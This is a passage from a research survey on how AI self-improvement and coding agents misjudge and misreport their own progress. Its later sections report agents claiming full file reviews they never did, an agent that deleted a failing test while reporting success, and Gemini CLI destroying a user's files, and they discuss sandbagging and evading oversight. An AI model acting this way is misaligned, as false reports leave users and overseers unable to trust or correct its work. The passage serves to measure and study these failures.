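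ZayxShawn used small Qwen2.5 models, with 40 items for selecting changes and 120 fresh items for checking each accepted change. In one experiment, the starting instructions included a harmful line, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Greedy acceptance found this improvement in most runs, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In a second experiment, where no large improvement was available, PACE accepted almost no changes. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% did not help, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

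The two sets of results are compatible. A strict rule is very unlikely to miss a single very large improvement, and it is right to reject every change when there is nothing to gain. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models improved in several smaller steps, which a strict rule with 16 items often missed. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and greedy acceptance captured all 18.

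### Comparisons that make gains disappear

Apart from selection, a reported improvement is also open to doubt because a search over many versions uses a lot of computation. That computation might have helped as much if the original system had used it on the tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this for automatic changes to an agent's harness, the software that surrounds its language model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the search did no better than simple ways of using the same amount of computation on the original agent, and the changes carried over poorly to held-out tasks. The search did help elsewhere, beating a search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a set of games.

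Task order can matter too. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined agents that write notes to themselves as they work through a series of tasks. The expected improvement was 1.5%, but performance fell by 4.5% when the tasks were shuffled.

A system can appear to improve without changing. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated Qwen3-8B twice without training it in between. They used a common test for new abilities, which counts problems that a model never solved before training but solves at least once afterwards. In the first evaluation, the model failed to solve 25 contest problems in 128 attempts each. In the second, it solved 7 of them, so it seemed to have gained the ability to solve 28% of those problems, though it had learned nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and then a 72% chance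 of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

Xu and colleagues also trained the model on its own answers, keeping those that agreed with its most common answer to each problem. Three runs that differed only in their random seed changed accuracy on the contest problems by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. A developer who ran the method once could have reported either a gain or a loss. Training on a stronger model's answers raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points every time.

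### Training on the model's own majority vote

Reinforcement learning can also use the majority answer to assign rewards. The model answers each problem many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one. This method doesn't require known correct answers, but it uses the model's agreement with itself as a proxy for correctness.

Suppose a model answers 12 in 60% of its attempts at a problem and 15 in the rest, and training rewards the majority answer, 12. If each round doubles the odds of that answer, its share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, whether or not 12 is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that an answer's share approaches 100% as long as it stays the majority answer and training keeps raising its share. In a related experiment, they trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, with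 its confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched the majority among 32 of its own. At first the model improved about as fast as it did when trained on correct answers, and at its best it roughly doubled its original accuracy on held-out contests. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. When all 32 answers agree, they all earn the full reward, so the model scored almost perfectly by its own measure.

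Other ways of rewarding a model for confidence fail differently. He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, because each added word lowers the probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones failed at around 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that long training caused failures in every model except one specialised in maths. That model remained stable with a majority-vote reward on maths problems, but collapsed after about 200 steps with a confidence reward.

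Voting results can improve while the model is failing. In one run by Xu and colleagues, the accuracy of the majority answers on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between two updates, and the votes became more nearly unanimous. Over the same period, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or prevented collapse in their experiments by training on the easiest third of the problems, or by taking all the votes from the original model before training began. Very small sets of problems were also safer, probably because the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time and has nothing more to learn.

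### Why wrong votes can still help

The early gains are surprising, since a vote can only return an answer that the model already prefers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step adds the changes suggested by many problems, 256 in the main experiment. Correct votes tend to push the model in a shared direction, while wrong votes push it in unrelated ones. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to 100 times one push, but in unrelated directions they add up to only about 10 times.

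Researchers measured the direction of an update by its cosine with the update from true answers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For five models, the update from majority-vote answers had an estimated cosine of 1, within the margin of error. Randomly reversing 20% of the true labels also left the cosine at about 1. When the researchers reversed 20% by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the cosine fell to 0.29, and when they reversed 31% this way, it was slightly negative.

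This explains how training on votes can work, but training on true answers still improved the model more. After 20 steps, the model's majority answers on a maths benchmark had improved from 74.7% to 77.2% correct with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Twenty steps are also too few to show the collapses that others saw after several hundred. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when a model's errors are no longer specific to each problem, as happens when it gives the same answer to every problem.

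### Checking progress on untouched items

The simplest remedy is to measure progress on items that were not used to choose the changes. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on a separate audit set, and compared the gain there with the gain on 300 other held-out items. The table covers 151 runs with 16 selection items, in which the real gain averaged 6.2 points. "Typical error" means root-mean-square error.

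| Source of the estimated gain | Average overstatement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| 16 audit items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 32 audit items | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 audit items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 audit items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Scoring two instructions on 64 items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop uses to test its candidates. This audit removes the average overstatement, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points, almost as much as the average real gain. It can therefore expose a false gain of 25 points but can't establish a real one of 3 points. Hu and Tang estimate that the latter would take a few hundred items. Shrinking the selection scores needs no extra evaluations and also removes most of the average error, but it left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular combinations of task and model.

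Shafayat and colleagues used a similar check to decide when to stop training. They set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with true answers, and stopped when the model's accuracy on them peaked. At that point the model was also close to its best on other tests. But once a developer uses an audit set to choose a stopping point or a version, the score on that set for the chosen option is also subject to the optimizer's curse, and an unbiased estimate requires another set.

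Scoring a system on held-out tests corrects for changes the system kept because they scored well by luck, but not for faults in how the tests measure success. If all the tests share the gap that let the faulty Django patch pass, a system that exploits the gap will score as well on the held-out tests as on the ones it used to choose its changes.

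## Coding agents that predict whether they will succeed

A self-improvement loop overstates its progress because a program picks the highest scores, regardless of what the language model would have estimated. A coding agent can also overestimate its own chance of success when asked, and agents did so in most tests published between December 2025 and October 2026.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

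In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Each model attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files but couldn't change them or see the test results.

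Before the work, it saw only the task and the original code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after a quarter, half and three-quarters of its steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
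|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

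In the ordinary review, the agents overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Success here means passing the benchmark's tests, which doesn't guarantee that a patch does what the user needs.

The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 in the ordinary review. Reviewers rated 72% of the failed patches at least 70% likely to succeed. The three models failed an average of 72 of the 100 tasks, so accepting every patch rated 70% or higher would have let through about 52 faulty patches per model.

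For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task involving a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

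The evidence for this pattern is weak. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The intervals overlap so much that the differences could be due to chance, although they were in the same direction for each model.

Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38 in those that failed. A drop in confidence therefore gave an operator little basis for stopping failing runs early to save money. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

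Claude's average estimate of the chance of success was 17% when three-quarters of the work was done but 61% for the finished patch. This may be because the reviewer responds to whether the work looks complete, which is weak evidence of whether it is correct.

Favouring their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models overestimated both sets of patches.

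### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

An ordinary reviewer tends to note what a patch does well and rarely tries to break it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told some reviewers to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the patch's chance of success. In one task, a patch that was meant to add a field to a library catalogue's search results failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that a later step would drop the new field from the output.

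On average, the bug-finding instructions brought the estimates closer to the actual success rates. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The average cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

An overconfident reviewer can reduce its calibration error by lowering every estimate, without getting better at recognising bad patches. This explains almost all of GPT's improvement. The bug-finding instructions lowered its estimates by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 points for patches that failed. Kaddour and colleagues compared this with Platt scaling, which uses known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual success rates. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, while the bug-finding instructions reduced it only to 0.30.

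Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. An operator can use the corrected estimates to predict how many patches will fail, but they are little help in identifying which ones.

Looking for bugs may have helped the other two models distinguish failed patches from successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant. Judging these reviews by test results may also understate their value, because a reviewer who finds a real bug that the tests miss will appear too pessimistic.

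Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before work began, the three models' estimates all fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When the estimates came from bug-finding reviewers, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Contracts that cost money to fail

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) examines what models do with such estimates. It reports three experiments using models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families.

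The first experiment covered 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model was warned that a wrong prediction could have very serious consequences, then estimated its chance of solving a task before trying it. The models ran with hidden reasoning switched off, because they could otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they could not.

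In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row. It could decline each contract or accept it, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. Before each decision, the model saw the results of its earlier contracts. Half the contracts were for tasks it could solve, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

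A model that estimates its chance of success as p expects to earn:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

A coding agent that gains $1 for completing a contract and loses $1 for failing expects to earn 50 cents on average if it estimates its chance of success at 75%. If its real chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average, and a sensible rule for accepting contracts can't correct the mistaken estimate.

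Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such sequences. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, although about half the contracts it accepted early on were likely to fail. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose.

Sonnet 3.5 was averse to risk, so a small drop in its confidence led it to decline many more contracts. This raised its earnings, even though it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mostly for the same reason.

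Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. A rational decision-maker should accept a contract if its estimated chance of success is above a certain threshold and decline it otherwise. The threshold may depend on how much money it has already made. For each level of profit, the researchers found the threshold that best fitted a model's choices, and these thresholds predicted nearly all of its decisions.

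They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At its threshold p, a model with profit w should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, this gives:

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p) / p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The calculated value always rose with profit, as it should for a rational decision-maker, but this is weak evidence because the equation produces a rising value for any threshold strictly between 0% and 100%. The consistent thresholds are better evidence, though a model that accepts almost every contract will fit a low threshold whether or not it takes its chance of success into account. The models also wrote their estimate and then their decision on a single line, which may have made the two more consistent.

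### Estimates after every tool call

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, worked on each task with up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or Python code. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue.

For most models, the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about a task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, AUROC was significantly higher after the work than at the first step.

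The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which made their estimates better at separating successes from failures. Their confidence on tasks they went on to fail rose more slowly but kept rising, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work, whereas Barkan and colleagues found that it rose in the Sonnet models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models and tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also used a separate agent to judge an unfinished run, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. That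 could explain rising confidence in an agent's own work, but neither coding experiment tested this directly.

More capable models were not consistently better at predicting whether they would succeed. On the short Python tasks, overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. More capable models tended to learn more from failed contracts, yet Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. On the longer tasks, GPT-4o was the weakest model and the only one to reduce its overconfidence substantially. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

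### Search results and code execution

The type of tool an agent uses may affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, January 2026) compared web search with running code. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning on using the tool. The table shows the model's average confidence on the questions it got wrong in each setting.

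| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback each tool gives. A search almost always returns some text that seems to support an answer, even when the text is irrelevant or misleading. A program may crash or print an impossible result, which shows that something is wrong.

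The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the search questions were about general knowledge and the code questions were about maths. Confidence in wrong answers also differs from overall overconfidence, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training. Average confidence was probably near 88% at the start and couldn't exceed 100% at the end, so the gap almost certainly narrowed, even though search made the errors harder to notice.

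Despite this finding, the Sonnet models became more overconfident on SWE-bench Verified while running commands and code. An impossible answer from a maths program reveals a mistake, but a coding agent often runs tests it wrote itself, which may be based on the same misunderstanding of the task as its code.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, each with a published specialist model the agent could use. Telling the agent which model belonged to the task and how to run it improved both its results and its calibration. Asking the agent to check its answer had little effect on how it checked, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behaviour substantially.

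### Models tested later in 2026

All the models in the two main coding studies now have successors. The closest test of newer models is a preliminary experiment in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026). Agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, without internet access. They then scored their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the results of the hidden tests.

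Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and the scores they gave themselves had little relation to how well they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, several times giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the actual score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

Opus 5 may be no better than Opus 4.8 at assessing its own work. Its results averaged 96.8%, which left almost no room to overestimate, while Opus 4.8 averaged 65.1% and often estimated its score at about 80%. An agent that always estimated 85% would look overconfident with Opus 4.8's results and underconfident with Opus 5's. On one unusually hard program, Opus 5 and Sol both detected that the work had gone badly but still estimated their scores at about 70%, when the actual results were 7% and 14.5%.

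Estimates of working time from the same project show how a fixed guess can look like self-knowledge. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict about 90 minutes for most tasks. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its predictions seemed accurate. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so similar predictions were about four times too long.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), Sánchez found a similar pattern outside coding. On an easy chart-reading test, GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfectly calibrated, with average confidence of 97.9% and accuracy of 97.1%. Claude Fable 5 was just as accurate but less confident, at 89.3%. On harder questions about financial documents, Sol was right 82.9% of the time when given only the relevant documents and 78.9% when they were mixed with others. Sánchez writes that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or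 wrong.

These results don't show whether newer coding agents are better at predicting success. The self-scores estimate the percentage of tests passed, not the probability of completing a task. A fair comparison would repeat the earlier experiments with new models on tasks they still fail about half the time.

### Whether agents act on their stated confidence

In all these experiments, the model states its confidence as a number, but that number may not guide its actions. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge this and respond by citing their contract experiment, in which stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts the models accepted.

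Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in January 2026. Models could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least:

λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident. A model that is 70% confident should abstain, because answering would lose it 2.3 points on average. Yet the models kept answering almost everything, even with a penalty of 100 and explicit instructions to use their confidence. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini reported 67% confidence on average, but with penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched its reported confidence only 26% of the time.

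The size of the penalty may explain much of the disagreement. Barkan and colleagues set both the gain from success and the loss from failure at $1, which corresponds to λ = 1. Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly matched stated confidence when the penalty was 5 or less. The contract experiment therefore doesn't show that a model will be careful when a failure does far more harm than a success does good, as may be the case when an agent can delete a customer's data.

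The model's stated confidence was still useful. When Wang and colleagues had a simple program, rather than the model, use that confidence and the threshold above to decide whether to answer, most of GPT-5-mini's losses on the hard questions disappeared.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (June 2026) proposed that stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with a typical difference in AUROC of 0.13. For the model's internal probabilities, the typical difference was about 0.02.

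On this account, a model's stated confidence is connected to how it acts, but partly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. That would fit with a reviewer whose confidence is high for both good and bad patches. Kumaran tested questions with short answers, so this may not hold for an agent that works through many steps.

Agents can also recognise a problem without acting on it. In October 2026, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (*Agentic Self-Awareness*) tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks that it couldn't properly complete. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks, but it also formally abandoned the task for the right reason, without making up a result, in only 40.6% of all tasks. Some of the difference may reflect the strict format for abandoning a task, but better confidence estimates alone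 wouldn't eliminate the difference.

Rewarding agents for stopping can also make them complete fewer of the tasks that are possible. Chen and colleagues searched for changes to the software around the model that would make it stop when it should. In a simulated shop, changes chosen only for this purpose did not improve the agent's performance on new impossible tasks, and it completed only 9 of 32 possible ones, down from 19. Each result comes from a single attempt per task, but the drop shows why a test of caution should include tasks that the agent can do.

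### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel, describes a 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, in which people and four chatbots predicted how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying sketches. Both groups tended to overestimate how well they would do.

People and chatbots differed mainly in how they estimated their scores after the task. People who expected to get 18 questions right and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterwards. The chatbots didn't adjust their estimates this way, and some became more confident. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated it had identified more than 14.

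This comparison doesn't show that a programmer would have predicted the coding results better. The chatbots in that study were at least as good as people at telling which questions they would get right, according to Barkan and colleagues. They didn't run their own human comparison because having people complete the long coding tasks would have been very expensive.

People commonly underestimate how long a task will take them, a tendency known as the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated how long their tasks would take. So an agent that overestimates its chance of success isn't necessarily optimistic about other aspects of its work.

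### Overconfidence as a risk and as a limit on risk

An overconfident agent will start tasks it should decline. Before starting work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave itself a 70% chance of success on average, but it succeeded on only 35% of the tasks. If each success gained $1 and each failure cost $1, it would expect to earn 40 cents per task but would lose 30 cents. It would also give its finished patches a 73% chance of success, so a company that relied on those ratings would accept many of the failures.

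An operator deciding which tasks to assign needs to know which ones are too hard for the agent, but to decide whether to accept a patch, the operator needs to know whether that particular attempt succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara found that a small agent trained to predict its results learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more difficulty telling successful from failed attempts at the same task.

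Barkan and colleagues point out that poor self-knowledge also limits some dangerous behaviour. In a cyberattack, for example, a failed action can alert the defenders. An agent that knew which actions would fail could avoid them and stay hidden for longer. The same applies to an agent that tries to evade human oversight.

Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's true ability on a test, also requires self-knowledge. Suppose a model could get 60 of 100 questions right but aims to score 50. If it predicts that it would get all 100 right, it will try on 50 questions and deliberately fail the rest, and will probably get only about 30 right. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

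Better calibration would help a well-behaved agent decline unsuitable work, but it would also help a misaligned agent act when it is likely to succeed. Overconfidence is an unreliable defence, because it may lead an agent to attempt harm more often and protects people only if the attempts fail and someone notices. Some models also became much more selective after a few failed contracts, without new training, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly. Their evidence comes from ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't show how well agents can predict the success of an attack or an attempt to avoid monitoring.

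Operators can get some of the benefit without giving the agent better self-knowledge. Platt scaling is done outside the agent and needs only its past estimates and results. *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further by using a separate program to check an agent's whole run for warning signs, such as sudden changes in confidence. The program outperformed other methods in both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. Operators can keep the corrected estimates from the agent, but an attacker with enough records of their own agent's past attempts could build the same kind of program.

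## Coding agents that report work they did not do

When a coding agent reports that it has read a file or run a test, it is describing its past actions, not predicting whether it will succeed. The software that runs the agent usually keeps a transcript of every command and its output. Overclaiming means reporting work as done when this transcript shows that it was not.

A false report can come from misjudgement, where the agent is wrong about what happened, or from misreporting, where it has the right information but gives the user a different account. Someone who reads only the final message may not be able to tell which occurred.

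### A failed command and a lost folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Gupta is a product manager at a cybersecurity firm and says he is not a developer. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, he asked the agent to move the files out of one of his coding folders. He published his account as anuraag2601 in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*.

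Gemini CLI ran a command to create a destination folder. The command failed, but the agent began moving files as if the folder existed. When a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name instead. Each later file then gets the same name and replaces the one before it, leaving only the last. This fits the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, which reports that the moves overwrote all but one file and that attempts to reverse them failed.

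The agent then gave Gupta an explanation that was partly a guess. It said that the first command had "likely failed silently" and that it had "misinterpreted" the moves that followed "as successful". It also said that the files were now in an unknown location, although according to the database most of them no longer existed.

On this evidence, the agent misjudged what had happened, acted on its mistake, and admitted the failure once it noticed. Checking that the folder existed before moving anything would have saved the files. A reviewer can still catch an agent's wrong belief about a finished patch, but an agent that is wrong in the middle of a task bases its next command on the error.

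### Comparing reports with records

To measure overclaiming, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench, a set of five long reviews. An agent had to do one of the following:

- audit the security of a billing service (100 files)
- review the configuration of a company's infrastructure (100 files)
- decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files)
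- vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- plan a software team's next block of work from its backlog (519 files)

The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. Each collection contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. The eight proprietary models could fit all the files in a collection into their context windows, so they did not need to skip any.

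The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent received at least one line from it that appeared nowhere else in the collection. This threshold was generous, since a keyword search that returned one such line was enough. If any file was untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed to have read everything. The researchers called a report misleading if it left out the gap or falsely claimed a full review, regardless of the agent's intentions or the quality of its findings.

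Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models. They misled the user in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. The table shows five of the models, and its last three columns give shares of incomplete runs.

| | Left files untouched | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
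| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service and wrote that it had read them all, "not a sample". The only planted defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it never opened.

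Other reports misled without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. The statement was true, but the agent had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file:

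| | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap left out | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, full review claimed | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

The last row shows that dishonest reports do not cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read, and only 1.8% of the others. The runs that admitted a gap did worst partly because many of them reviewed the proofs, where defects were harder to spot. Dishonest reports still matter, because a user who believes a partial review was complete has no reason to check the rest.

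### Dividing the work among subagents

Many coding agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps, using three Claude and three GPT models. They required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that left files untouched | 57% | 33% |
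| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough, so fewer were incomplete and the total number of misleading reports fell. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was even less likely to disclose it. Most of this change came from the Claude models, which failed to disclose 65% of their incomplete reviews without delegation and 88% with it. The GPT models were already at 95%.

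An agent that delegates work doesn't see everything its subagents do and may believe what they report. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. The main agent's false report could then be a misjudgement, even if a subagent had misreported its work.

These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of incomplete runs, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

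### Why ordinary sessions give a much lower rate

In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published Selena Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of about 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and from Transluce's own work. A language model read each transcript and judged whether the agent had overstated its success. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work.

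Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The rate for the two collections together is about 1%, but the study's summary gives it as around 2%.

Part of the difference from OverclaimBench comes from the tasks. In every OverclaimBench run, an agent had to work through at least 100 files, which gave it many chances to skip something. Real sessions include many short jobs that an agent can finish easily. Even within the Transluce study, the same rubric gave very different rates for two groups of users.

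The Transluce figure also covers only severe cases. To qualify, the behaviour had to be blatant and persistent, show signs of malicious intent, or have serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product. A report that did not mention three unread files would probably not qualify, but it would count as misleading under OverclaimBench.

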